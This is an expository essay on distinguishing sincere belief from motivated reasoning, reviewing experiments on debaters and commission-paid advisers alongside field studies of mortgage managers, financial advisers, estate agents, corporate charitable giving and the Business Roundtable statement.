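Schwardmann and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bullock and others in which paying people for accuracy reduced the differences between political partisans' answers to factual questions. The findings about debaters therefore don't show that everyone who says something convenient believes it.

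The effects were on average about a fifth as large as those in earlier laboratory studies, perhaps because the earlier researchers had chosen topics that were easy to be biased about, or because striking results are easier to publish. The more experienced debaters showed about half as much bias as the others in their factual beliefs, but just as much in their confidence. The adjudicators, who were experienced debaters themselves, predicted the bias and somewhat overestimated it for factual beliefs, so a profession's familiarity with a bias evidently does not eliminate it.

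Hearing the other side's arguments had little effect on the debaters, but having to produce them may have more. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the motorcycle lawsuit to 49 pairs of business students and asked some of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining.

| | Ordinary bargaining | After listing weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
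| Pairs who failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

The instructions also warned students that judges often disappoint people on their side, so some may have adjusted their predictions without changing their view of the case. But Babcock and colleagues had earlier found that telling bargainers about the bias made no difference, because they expected their opponents to be biased but not themselves. The filter firm's board might therefore learn more by asking the director to write the case against her own leaflet than by warning her about bias or inviting a critic to a meeting.

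### Learning about a commission first or last

In the lawsuit, people were less biased if they had read the evidence before they knew their side. *Bribing the Self*, published in 2020 by the economist Uri Gneezy and three colleagues, applied the same idea to financial advice. Advisers could earn a commission for recommending one of two investments, and they learned about it either before or after judging the options. Those who knew about the commission first gave more biased advice. In their survey of earlier experiments, Schwardmann and colleagues report that the timing changed advisers' beliefs about which investment the client would prefer by 34 percentage points, in a sample of 900 online workers.

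Nobody paid these advisers for accurate beliefs, so some may have claimed a belief that matched their advice. The timing is still informative, because every adviser knew about both the investments and the commission before recommending anything. An adviser who was simply lying for money would have lied just as readily whichever they had learned about first.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, two of Gneezy's co-authors, then tested whether advisers would choose to be biased. Their paper, *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (2023), reports a series of experiments with 9,323 advisers. Product A paid the client $2 with a probability of 60%. Product B paid $2 with a probability of either 80% or 40%, each equally likely. The adviser saw the result of one random draw from B, either $2 or nothing, and earned 15 cents for recommending whichever product carried the commission.

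After a draw of nothing, B is three times as likely to be the bad version as the good one, and is worth $1.00 to the client on average, compared with $1.20 for A. An adviser with a commission on B could gain 15 cents by recommending it, at an average cost to the client of 20 cents. When the draw and the commission conflicted like this, 79% of advisers who learned about the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62% of those who saw the draw first. When there was no conflict, the order made no clear difference.

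The order accounts for only 17 of those 79 percentage points. Some of the remaining advisers may have misunderstood the draw or preferred A because its odds were certain, but many may have known their advice was bad and given it for the money.

In the main experiment, advisers could say whether they wanted to see the commission or the draw first. Among 712 people who said they worked in finance or law, 45% asked to see the commission first, compared with 55% of a general online sample. When seeing the commission first cost 5 cents, a third of the commission, 41% of advisers paid for it. When seeing the draw first cost 5 cents, 30% paid. When the commission was one cent, only 13% were willing to pay to see it first. Advisers who made more selfish choices in a separate task were more likely to want to see the commission first.

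The researchers sometimes overrode these requests, which let them separate the effect of what advisers wanted from the effect of the order they got. Among advisers who faced a conflict and got their preferred order, those who had asked for the commission first recommended the paid product 19 to 20 percentage points more often than those who had asked for the draw first. There was no such gap among those who did not get their preferred order. It seems that advisers who wanted to be biased also needed to get the order they had asked for.

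Seeing the commission first still biased people who had chosen that order. This is some evidence that people can deceive themselves on purpose, which some philosophers doubt, though choosing to see a commission first is milder than choosing to believe a falsehood.

The researchers also paid advisers for accurate beliefs about product B. Advisers changed their beliefs less when the draw conflicted with the commission than when it suited them, which is consistent with discounting bad news. Those who asked to see the commission first, and did, changed their beliefs less after both kinds of draw, and there was only weak evidence that they especially discounted unwelcome ones. The commission may have distracted them from the evidence as well as tempting them to reject it.

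Multiplying the stakes by 10 or 100 did not significantly change the effect of the order. Lai, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, have registered a laboratory replication that runs until February 2027.

These results suggest that an observer could look at whether people in a firm learn which finding would be profitable before they see the evidence. If the filter director asks which lead result would sell more filters before she reads the laboratory's report, she is in the same position as the advisers who saw the commission first. To get a fair reading, a firm could have its chemist write up her conclusions before anyone tells her what the sales team hopes for.

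### When ordinary updating looks like bias

Outside these experiments, people who disagree usually differ in both their prior beliefs and what they want. This makes motivated reasoning hard to identify, because someone who updates correctly from different prior beliefs can look just like someone who is rejecting bad news.

Suppose the filter director starts out 80% sure that the local water is dangerous, and a manager at the water company is only 20% sure. Both think a certain laboratory is equally likely to be sound, giving the right answer 90% of the time, or worthless, giving answers no better than a coin toss. The laboratory reports that the water is safe. The table shows what each should conclude according to Bayes' rule.

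| | Filter director | Water company manager |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the water is dangerous, before the report | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that a sound laboratory would report "safe" | 26% | 74% |
| Chance that the laboratory is sound, after the report | 34% | 60% |
| Chance that the water is dangerous, after the report | 63% | 10% |

The director expects a sound laboratory to find danger, so a report of "safe" makes her doubt the laboratory. If it had reported "dangerous", she would have put the chance that it was sound at 60%, and the manager would have put it at 34%. Neither has made a mistake, and their wishes played no part in the calculation, although to an observer each seems to trust the laboratory only when it says what their employer would like to hear.

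The director's 80% might itself come from years of wishful thinking, but the observer can't learn that from how she treats this report.

In 2020 the psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued that much research on political reasoning has this problem. Their paper, *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticises two common designs. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary its conclusion, and people rate its methods more highly when the conclusion suits their politics. In the other, researchers vary which party endorses a policy or claim.

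Randomly assigning people to these versions does not solve the problem. Switching a study's conclusion changes both whether readers will welcome it and how well it fits what they already believe. Switching the party that endorses a policy changes how much reason readers have to trust the source. A voter who has usually agreed with her party's policies can reasonably take its endorsement as a sign that she would agree with this one too. Tappin and his colleagues concluded that these designs often cannot show that political motives affect reasoning, not that such motives have no effect.

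The experiments on lawsuits and debates are less vulnerable because they assign people's interests at random. Plaintiffs and defendants had the same beliefs on average before they learned their sides. Schwardmann and colleagues credit Tappin and others with a related objection, that someone asked by an experimenter to defend a view may infer that it is correct. Debaters know that their sides are random, so they can infer nothing from them. The case of Moore's agents is less clear, since each had read a client's valuation and might reasonably have learned from it. But their side still mattered after the researchers controlled for those valuations.

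Even though sides were assigned at random, debaters may have favoured their own side by mistake, not because they wanted it to be right. They came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, which is natural when preparing a speech in 15 minutes. If they then judged the motion by the arguments they had thought of, and forgot that they had been looking for arguments for their own side, that alone would bias them towards it. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this lopsided search accounts for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. They cannot say whether debaters failed to correct for it out of carelessness or because the result was welcome. In either case, the debaters sincerely held a view that they would not have held if assigned the other side.

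Randomising sides does not help with interests that people already have, such as loyalty to a party. The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment for such interests, published in 2024 as *The Fake News Effect*. He asked people factual questions on political topics such as crime and immigration. For each question they gave a median guess, meaning a number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then saw a message that placed the answer either above or below their guess. The message came from one of two equally likely sources, one that always sent true messages and one that always sent false ones. Thaler paid people for accurately judging the chance that the message came from the truthful source.

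A person who follows Bayes' rule has nothing to go on here. If the message is "higher", then:

P(truthful | "higher") = ½ × P(higher) / [½ × P(higher) + ½ × P(lower)]

Each message says that the correct answer is higher or lower than the participant's own guess. Participants consider the two equally likely, so they should give the message a one-half chance of being true whichever it says. This holds whether they think crime is soaring or falling, so prior beliefs can't explain why anyone would trust one message more than the other. On average, though, Thaler's participants put more trust in messages that suited their politics.

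The design depends on people reporting their medians correctly. If the filter director guessed that 12% of taps were contaminated but really thought there was a 60% chance that the figure was higher, she would be right to give a "higher" message a 60% chance of being true. Random errors would cancel out across many people, but the errors would not cancel out if people tended to guess too cautiously in the direction their politics favoured. With that reservation, Thaler's result is stronger evidence of motivated reasoning than the older political experiments, because researchers did not need to know how strongly each person believed something beforehand.

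### People who approve of their own bias

Paying for accuracy works best when people believe one answer and perhaps give another in public. Many people's moral beliefs are not so simple. Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants often knew about their own moral bias and approved of it.

People seem to judge others in a similar way. In a 2021 paper, *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, the same researchers asked people to evaluate beliefs in everyday situations, such as whether a friend is guilty of a crime. Participants demanded less evidence for morally beneficial beliefs than for morally risky ones, and sometimes thought that a person ought to believe more than the evidence supported.

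It is hard to say whether someone who knowingly believes more than the evidence supports is sincere. Suppose the director thinks that anyone responsible for children's health should assume the worst about lead. She tells the public meeting that the water is dangerous, and she means it. She gives her own children filtered water and loses sleep over the old pipes. Offered $1,000 for an accurate estimate, she might still write down a much lower figure than the one she gave the meeting, because she has always known that the tests were mixed. An experimenter who saw only the two figures would conclude that she had lied to the meeting, but she would say that the experimenter had asked her a different question.

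When people's private estimates, given for money, are more moderate than their public statements, the gap may come from lying, or from a belief that they hold partly on moral grounds and would defend on those grounds. This ambiguity is less of a problem in the experiments on bargainers, agents and debaters, because the participants' private answers stayed biased even when the researchers paid for accuracy.

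Admitting to a moral bias can also be convenient. "I would rather be too careful about lead" sounds better than "I would rather sell more filters", and at this firm both preferences produce the same leaflet. They would produce different decisions if equally thin evidence suggested that the firm's own filters leach a little lead, because someone who really prefers to be too careful would want to warn customers.

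## What professionals do with their own money

Experimenters who pay people for accuracy usually offer a few dollars. Someone who buys a house just before prices fall can lose far more, so some economists have studied what insiders do with their own money. If the filter director knows that the local water is clean, she has no reason to buy a filter for herself. So if she has one in her own kitchen and keeps paying for new cartridges, she probably believes what she tells her customers.

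Her choice is harder to interpret if she gets filters free, or if she worries that a journalist might ask what she drinks at home. She might also live in a new house with plastic pipes, where she could drink from the tap without contradicting anything she says in public. A good test therefore uses a purchase that costs the insider a lot and that customers are unlikely to see. It also compares insiders with similar people who have no inside knowledge, since many people buy water filters without knowing anything about lead.

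### Bankers who bought houses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks bundled home loans and sold investors a share in the repayments, a practice called securitisation. House prices in 20 large US urban areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell more than 30% by 2011. Many people suspected that the bankers had seen the crash coming. The official inquiry wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions".

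Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this suspicion in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*. They drew names from the public list of 1,760 people registered for the securitisation industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, with extra names from the firms most closely associated with the crisis. They continued until they had found 400 people in public records who worked on home loans. Most were vice-presidents, senior vice-presidents or managing directors whose jobs involved trading mortgage bonds and understanding what they were worth. The researchers used deeds and tax records to identify the homes these people had bought and sold.

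A banker might buy a bigger house just because she received a large bonus. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared the managers with 400 analysts who followed the shares of large companies outside housebuilding. The analysts worked for similar firms, and many probably earned more during the boom too, but they had no special knowledge of mortgages. The researchers also chose 400 lawyers of similar age and location, none of them specialists in property law, to represent wealthy people in general.

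Managers who foresaw the crash could have sold their homes between 2004 and 2006, while prices were high. Not selling is weak evidence that a manager didn't foresee the crash, because moving is expensive and nobody can tell exactly when a boom will end. But anyone who expected trouble could at least have avoided buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Securitisation managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
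|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought an extra home or a more expensive one, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought an extra home or a more expensive one, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Bought an extra home or a more expensive one, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

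The managers showed no sign of selling early, and they bought more often than the other groups in all three years. After adjusting for age and for whether people already owned several homes, the gap between managers and analysts in 2005 was statistically significant, but the gap between managers and lawyers was not. The evidence that the managers lacked caution is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were unusually keen to buy.

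By the end of 2010, all three groups were worse off than if they had kept the homes they owned at the start of 2000, and the managers had lost more by trading than the analysts had. Managers whose firms issued mortgage bonds did about 6 percentage points worse than managers whose firms invested in them. If the issuers had known something the investors did not, we would expect them to have protected themselves better.

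Cheng and colleagues also checked whether managers might have foreseen the crash and bought anyway. A manager who knew that her bonuses would not last should have chosen a cheaper home relative to her income. But the average purchase rose from 3.2 times a manager's income before the boom to 3.4 times during it, and the ratio for analysts rose similarly, from 2.9 to 3.1. A manager who planned to leave her lender with the losses should have borrowed a larger share of the price, but the typical loan stayed at about 80%. Managers did sell slightly more homes than analysts in 2007 and 2008, though this seems to have been mainly because some had lost their jobs.

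Property records can't show whether a manager bet against housing in the financial markets, although such bets were difficult and expensive. The conference list would also miss anyone who foresaw trouble and left the industry before 2006. A well-informed minority might also not be visible in an average. In a group of about 300 homeowners, six managers who foresaw the crash and sold in 2005 would have raised that year's sale rate by only two per 100, too little for a comparison of this size to detect.

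These managers did not run the banks. Cheng and colleagues chose them partly because they were closer to the mortgage market than chief executives were. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which mortgage bonds were called garbage, usually written by people involved in creating such bonds and rarely by top executives. If the managers did not foresee the crash, their bosses may well have missed it too, but this study provides no direct evidence of what the bosses believed.

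The emails also reveal a more serious limitation. An insider's purchases are evidence of whether a public statement was sincere only if both depend on the same belief. A trader could know that a particular bundle of loans to people with poor credit was bad, sell it to a client as sound, and still expect house prices in general to keep rising. Buying a second home in California would then suggest that she was sincere about the housing market, but not that she was honest with her client. In the 2013 version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues stress that their results do not contradict the evidence that bad incentives led lenders to relax their standards.

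### Financial advisers who took their own advice

Financial advisers can buy the same investments they recommend. Many charge clients nothing directly and live on commissions from the investment funds they sell. They mostly recommend actively managed funds, whose managers try to pick the best investments. These funds usually cost more than index funds, which track a market, and tend to leave investors with less after fees. An adviser who recommends active funds might be misleading her clients for the commission, or she might believe these funds are better.

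Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, studied more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients of two large Canadian firms between 1999 and 2013. About three-quarters of the advisers kept personal investments at their firm, which clients could see only if the adviser chose to reveal them.

The advisers invested much as their clients did. Both groups put more than 98% of their money into actively managed funds and favoured funds that had recently done well. The funds' annual fees averaged 2.44% for advisers and 2.35% for clients. After fees, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than they could have expected from passive investments with similar risks, which the paper reports as a net return of about −3%.

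The similarity arose at least partly because clients followed their advisers. When an adviser died, retired or left the industry, the clients usually moved as a group to another adviser. Their purchases then matched the new adviser's, in both fund and timing, more than four times as often as before. Funds that advisers bought but none of their clients held tended to be riskier and more expensive. In a 2018 version of the paper, Linnainmaa and colleagues calculate that advisers would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly.

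But an adviser might buy a poor fund to help her sell it, by telling clients she has put her own savings into it. This could be worthwhile, according to figures in a 2016 version by Linnainmaa and colleagues. The average adviser had about C$112,000 of her own invested and looked after C$6.2 million for clients. Falling 3% short would cost her about C$3,400 a year. A continuing commission of 0.5% on her clients' money, typical of one common type of fund, would bring in about C$31,000 a year before her firm took its share.

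If advisers held these funds only to impress clients, they should have stopped buying them once they had no clients. More than 400 advisers in the data stopped advising, and nearly 90% of them kept an account at their old firm.

| Habit | While advising | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Past-year performance rank of funds bought (100 is best) | 63 | 58 |
| Share of purchases in actively managed funds | 99.5% | 98.6% |
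| Yearly trading, as a share of the portfolio | 35% | 53% |
| Fee rank among funds of the same broad type (100 is dearest) | 46 | 46 |

Former advisers were a little less drawn to recent winners and traded more often, but they kept buying expensive, actively managed funds. The figures on performance, active management and fees cover new purchases, so they do not just reflect old funds that the advisers had not sold. However, each of those comparisons includes fewer than 200 people and leaves out advisers who moved their savings elsewhere, some of whom may have realised that such funds were a poor choice.

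Linnainmaa and colleagues also looked at advisers whose own savings were large compared with their clients' investments. These advisers had the most to lose from buying bad funds for show, yet their investing habits matched their clients' more closely than other advisers' did. This finding and the behaviour of advisers who left make it unlikely that most advisers were only pretending to believe in the funds.

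An adviser who believes in active funds may still take advantage of a client. *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an early version of the study, examines funds that charge clients a penalty for selling within several years. When the penalty expired, advisers tended to move clients into a new fund, almost always of the same style. The switch did little for the client but could earn the adviser a new commission.

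The finding that advisers mean well is convenient for the financial industry, which helped pay for the research. According to the published article, five financial institutions gave data and C$55,000 to the university where Previtero then worked. They are unlikely to have welcomed the finding about returns, though, and the conclusion that advisers are sincere is based on trading records, not on what advisers said about themselves.

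### Estate agents selling their own homes

It matters that these advisers behaved like their customers, because some insiders use their knowledge to choose differently. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite research in which pharmacists and chefs tended to buy cheaper store-brand products instead of national brands.

Estate agents seem to behave differently when they sell their own homes. An agent usually earns a small percentage of the sale price. Suppose her share is 1.5%, and waiting longer would raise the price of a $300,000 house by 3.7%, or $11,100. She would gain only about $167 by waiting, so she might prefer to persuade the owner to accept an early offer. If she owned the house, she would have a much stronger reason to wait.

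In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) compared real estate agents' own homes with homes they sold for clients. After accounting for the features in their data, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. This is what one would expect if agents encouraged clients to sell too cheaply and too quickly.

Later research suggests that the price difference may come from the houses instead. *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and colleagues, 2020) used the wording of property listings to account for features that earlier studies had left out. For example, a listing might mention a new kitchen when the sales records give only the number of rooms. In a 2018 working paper on the same question, agents' homes in Phoenix and Atlanta appeared to sell for 3 to 4% more, but this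 premium faded once the researchers accounted for the listing text. If agents simply own nicer houses, the higher prices are not evidence that they mislead clients. It is less clear that this would explain why agents' homes also take longer to sell.

Even if agents get better prices for themselves, they may not be lying to clients. An agent selling her own home might think carefully about whether to hold out for more, yet never ask herself that question on a client's behalf. She would then be sincere when she recommended accepting an early offer, though her interests would have influenced her advice. She might also be in less of a hurry to move than her clients. A difference in behaviour is a reason to suspect insincerity, but observers should rule out explanations like these before concluding that an agent is insincere.

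### Other sources of sincere belief

The advisers probably believed in the funds they sold, and the mortgage managers probably believed that house prices would hold up. It doesn't follow that either group believed these things because of their interests.

They may simply have made a common mistake. Index funds had only 1.5% of the Canadian fund market, and investors who choose their own funds also tend to chase past winners and prefer active funds, although they earn no commission. Cheng and colleagues similarly accept that a manager who reasoned perfectly from the information she had might not have recognised the housing bubble.

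Training by their firms can't be the main reason some advisers believed in active management, because they already bought expensive, actively managed funds and past winners as ordinary clients, before they started work. Which of the two firms a client used also made little difference. Statistical models that included the firm and the client's characteristics explained only 0.9% of the variation in clients' preference for active funds, compared with 18% when they also included the adviser's identity.

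Self-selection is a more plausible explanation. These two firms checked little beyond an adviser's licence, but someone who thinks most people should buy an index fund and leave it alone may not want to spend a career recommending anything else.

Motivated reasoning could still have played a part. An adviser who believed in active funds before she joined might have changed her mind after years of poor results if her income had not depended on selling them. Her behaviour after leaving does not rule this out, because a motivated belief can persist after the motive is gone. In Schwardmann and colleagues' study, debaters kept most of their bias after moving on to other motions. A retired adviser may also not want to believe she cost her clients money.

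The mortgage managers' losses are similarly ambiguous. Managers at firms that issued bonds had a lot to gain from a rising market and did worst with their own homes, as you would expect from wishful thinking. But those firms may have attracted optimists. Cheng and colleagues say their tests cannot distinguish between possible reasons for the managers' lack of awareness.

When insiders buy what they sell, that is evidence that they sincerely believe in it, but it can't show whether their belief is impartial or motivated, because they would spend their own money the same way in either case. To tell the two apart, researchers could randomly assign new advisers to earn more from either index funds or active funds, then compare what the two groups bought for themselves.

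The test also works only for beliefs about things that affect the insider. A filter in the director's own kitchen suggests she worries about lead, but not that she cares whether other people drink it. If she says she sells filters to protect the public, her own purchases can support the factual part of this justification but not the moral part.

Australia and the United Kingdom have banned commissions on financial advice, but the effect of such a ban should depend on why advisers give poor advice. If they had been lying to earn commissions, their advice should improve quickly. If they were mistaken for reasons unrelated to pay, a ban would change little, and Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest that better education or screening would help more. If commissions had encouraged advisers to hold on to a convenient belief, advice might improve only slowly, as advisers who had never depended on that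 belief replaced them.

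## Companies' public purposes compared with their conduct and internal records

Bankers and financial advisers reveal some of their beliefs through what they buy for themselves. A company makes no personal purchases, but an observer who doubts its stated purpose can compare its conduct with that of similar companies, or read what its staff wrote to one another when they did not expect outsiders to see it. Researchers can study the conduct of hundreds of companies at once, but conduct is an unreliable guide to what anyone believed. Internal records can reveal much more, although only a few companies' records become public.

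### Charitable gifts and regulation

Large American companies often run charitable foundations and present their gifts as help for the community. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, investigated whether the gifts also help the companies influence regulation. Before making a rule, a US federal agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider comments from the public. If a company that sells water filters tells a regulator that old pipes are dangerous, she will allow for the company's financial interest. She will probably give more weight to the same message from a children's charity, unless she knows that the company helps fund the charity.

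Grants from company foundations are hard to trace. A foundation must list its grants above $5,000 in its tax return, but it gives only each recipient's name and location, not the number that identifies a charity in official records. Bertrand and colleagues used software to match these names to a register of nonprofit organisations, and then to commenters on a government website between 2003 and 2016. They studied the foundations of companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 or the S&P 500, two lists of large US companies.

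The researchers then checked, for every pairing of a company with a nonprofit, whether both had commented on the same rule in a given year. This happened in 0.175% of cases. If the company had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before, the chance was 0.133 percentage points higher, an increase of 76%. This estimate compares each pair with itself at other times, so a drug company's lasting preference for medical charities cannot explain it. In a stricter test, which also allowed for how active each company and each nonprofit was that year, the increase was 46%. Grants made the year after the comments showed no such link in the strictest test, so companies do not seem to have been paying for comments afterwards.

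The chance was very small to begin with, so a 76% increase amounts to about 13 extra cases for every 10,000 pairs in a year. But a large company funds many nonprofits, and for about 10% of the average company's comments, a nonprofit it had recently funded commented on the same rule.

Bertrand and colleagues also compared the wording of the comments, using software that gave more weight to rarer words. After a recent grant, a company and a nonprofit wrote comments that were more alike than usual for that pair, by about 6% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the similarity scores vary). The difference is small, and the statistical evidence that it is not due to chance is weak. Similar words can also express opposite opinions, so the researchers scored how negative each comment was. Recent grantees were neither more nor less likely than other nonprofits to match their donors' tone.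 This test provides no evidence that grants change which side a nonprofit takes, but it was rough because it relied on a list of negative words designed for financial reports.

Regulators may nevertheless pay more attention to a company when its grantees also comment on a proposed rule. The explanations that agencies publish with final rules were 16% of a standard deviation closer to a company's comment when one of its recent grantees had also commented. It is less clear what companies gain from this. *Corporate Money in Politics*, a policy brief by Bombardini, one of the researchers, describes the answer to what this corporate money buys as "essentially incomplete".

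These patterns could mean that nonprofits sell their comments. A more benign explanation is that a company looks for groups that already agree with it about a coming rule and donates money so they can take part. Bertrand and colleagues doubt that this explanation is enough, because a company would have to time its gifts to the moments when a particular nonprofit agreed with it most. They accept that this is possible, and their evidence on wording is too weak to rule it out.

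Both kinds of nonprofit probably exist. In 2014 the electricity company Florida Power and Light wanted the state to weaken its energy-saving targets. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had received $225,000 from the company and filed comments supporting it, copied word for word from its lobbying materials. "If we wanted the money, we had to," the branch's director later said. The branch's justification was insincere if it did not believe the comments it filed.

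The Greenlining Institute campaigns for poorer communities to have better access to credit. Bank of America gave it $150,000 in 2010, and the next year the bank and the institute both objected that a proposed mortgage rule would stop some families from buying homes. In Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier*, the institute's chief executive said that funding had never influenced its advocacy, and that it took similar comments from banks as a sign that its own arguments were working. This account is plausible given the institute's mission, but the denial is better evidence of sincerity than of impartiality, because the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments greatly underestimated how far their clients had influenced them.

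A company can mislead a regulator even if every nonprofit it funds is impartial. Suppose ten children's charities are worried about lead and ten others think different dangers matter more. If the filter firm pays for the first ten to write to the regulator, she will receive ten honest letters and may conclude that children's charities agree about lead. In a summary also called *Hall of Mirrors*, Fisman therefore proposes telling regulators about financial ties between commenters, without banning the gifts.

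*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by four of the same researchers, examined charitable gifts that might please politicians. A company's foundation was more likely to give to charities in a representative's district when the representative sat on more of the congressional committees that dealt with issues the company lobbied on. When a representative left Congress, giving to the district fell for a time and then recovered. Nonprofits with a politician on the board were more than four times as likely to receive corporate grants as similar nonprofits without one.

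The researchers estimated how much of corporate charity is political by comparing it with the campaign money that companies channel through political action committees, which they assumed was entirely political. Campaign money responded strongly to committee seats and charity responded weakly:

political share of charity = 0.040 / 0.637 ≈ 6.3%

The figures 0.040 and 0.637 are the percentage changes in charity and in campaign money for each 1% increase in the number of relevant issues a representative's committees cover. For 2014, the estimate implies about $1.13 billion of politically motivated charity, or 2.5 times what political action committees gave to candidates. The estimate depends on the strong assumption that a committee seat makes both kinds of giving more useful to the company by the same proportion. If the seat mattered twice as much for campaign money as for charity, the politically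 motivated share of charity would be 12.6%.

Even by the higher figure, more than 87% of corporate charity would not have this motive. Some of the rest may serve the company in other ways, such as by pleasing customers or staff, but these numbers offer little support for the idea that companies give mainly to win over politicians.

### A promise to serve everyone

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, published a new statement on the purpose of a corporation. Since 1997 it had held that companies exist mainly to serve their shareholders. In the new statement, 181 chief executives committed to delivering value to all stakeholders, including customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. A year later the association's president wrote that companies had "held to their commitments".

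Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, looked for signs of that commitment in the official documents of 128 public companies that had signed. Within two years, 105 had updated the guidelines that direct their boards. Only nine changed what the guidelines said about the company's purpose, and 57 kept language that put shareholders first. Apple, for example, updated its guidelines on the statement's first anniversary and kept a sentence about serving shareholders' long-term interests, with no mention of anyone else.

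Some shareholders proposed that their companies carry out the promise. All twenty-six companies that received such proposals resisted, by trying to keep them off the ballot or by recommending a vote against them. Most said that signing the statement did not require them to change anything. Bebchuk and Tallarita also found no company that tied its directors' pay to how well it treated stakeholders. They concluded that the statement was mostly for show.

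Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, disagree, although they accept that companies still put shareholders first. Almost 70% of the public US companies whose chief executives signed the statement are incorporated in Delaware, where courts expect directors to serve shareholders, so the executives are unlikely to have meant to renounce that duty. On their reading, the signatories were saying that companies have moral duties to other people and that treating those people well makes shareholders richer in the long run. Someone who believed this could sign in good faith without changing the guidelines.

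They also argue that signing gives investors some information. An executive who signs and then treats workers badly risks public embarrassment. Executives who never meant to keep the promise are more likely to break it, so they have more reason not to sign. This argument is sound only if the embarrassment does real damage. A company seems to have risked little if it can tell its shareholders, without much consequence, that the statement requires nothing new.

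If companies refused to change because they already treated people well, their conduct should show it. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 signatories with 3,961 other companies in 2018 and 2020, the years before and after the statement. It weighted the other companies so that, as a group, they resembled the signatories in market value, profitability, debt and similar features. In a given year, signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have a recorded violation of federal law. The gap was 14.3 points for labour laws and 10.8 points for environmental laws. Signatories did not improve relative to the others after signing.

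Companies with more workplaces tend to collect more fines, so the comparison companies need to be about as large as the signatories. Raghunandan and Rajgopal report that the result holds when they match companies by number of employees or by total assets. But the median fine for a workplace safety violation is under $10,000, and a company with hundreds of sites could easily incur one in most years without treating its workers unusually badly. The researchers also acknowledge that signatories might improve later. Their results are good evidence that the signatories were not already model employers, but weaker evidence that they were worse than other companies.

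Dammann and Lawrence reached a more favourable conclusion using different measures. Signatories had higher ratings for their treatment of employees, communities and the environment, and their ratings for employees and communities later improved. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had higher ratings, but they think such ratings mainly reward companies for publishing a lot about themselves. In their earlier research, the ratings were unrelated to companies' emissions or legal violations. Dammann and Lawrence also found that signatories were slightly more likely to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and this objection does not apply to that finding.

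Both sides could be right about their own measures, since a company can publish long reports, leave Russia and still break safety laws. Legal violations are the better test of how a company treats its workers, but they can't show whether its chief executive signed cynically. She may have believed her company treated people well because nobody had told her about the violations, or because she had never asked.

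### Reading a company's private papers

Private documents can fill this gap, but they are easy to misread. Bertrand and colleagues describe a leaked document in which the Mobil Foundation, the charitable arm of an oil company, set out its planned grants for 1994. Most entries include a paragraph headed "Benefits to Mobil". One $15,000 grant was for an academy whose contacts could "challenge the EPA [Environmental Protection Agency] behind-the-scenes". In another entry, staff noted that Mobil had persuaded a safety council to oppose compulsory alternative fuels until studies showed that they reduced the risk of death or injury.

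This is strong evidence that the foundation considered Mobil's interests, and outsiders would not have learned it from an annual report. But the document was also written to get the grant approved. An employee who simply admired the academy's research would still have had to fill in the paragraph about benefits, much as the filter director has to talk about margins when she asks for a budget. The grants that Bertrand and colleagues identified as most relevant to regulation made up about 10% of the foundation's giving.

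An internal document can also reveal one kind of deceit and leave another unproved. In 2010 an executive at Monsanto, which made the weedkiller Roundup, wrote that the key to funding outside advocates was "keeping Monsanto in the background" so that the information would stay credible. The executive clearly wanted to hide who was paying. But someone who believed the company's products were safe would have had the same reason to hide it, so the email does not show that Monsanto disbelieved what the advocates said. Showing that would require evidence of what the people responsible for a public claim thought about it.

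### Tobacco and Exxon

The American tobacco companies come closest to meeting this standard. In January 1954, soon after experiments linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, the leading manufacturers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers. They accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and said they believed their products were not harmful.

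The US government sued the cigarette companies in 1999 under a law against racketeering. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public. She found that from at least 1953 until at least 2000 they had falsely denied that smoking harms health. She also found that they had denied that nicotine is addictive while designing cigarettes to deliver enough of it to keep people smoking.

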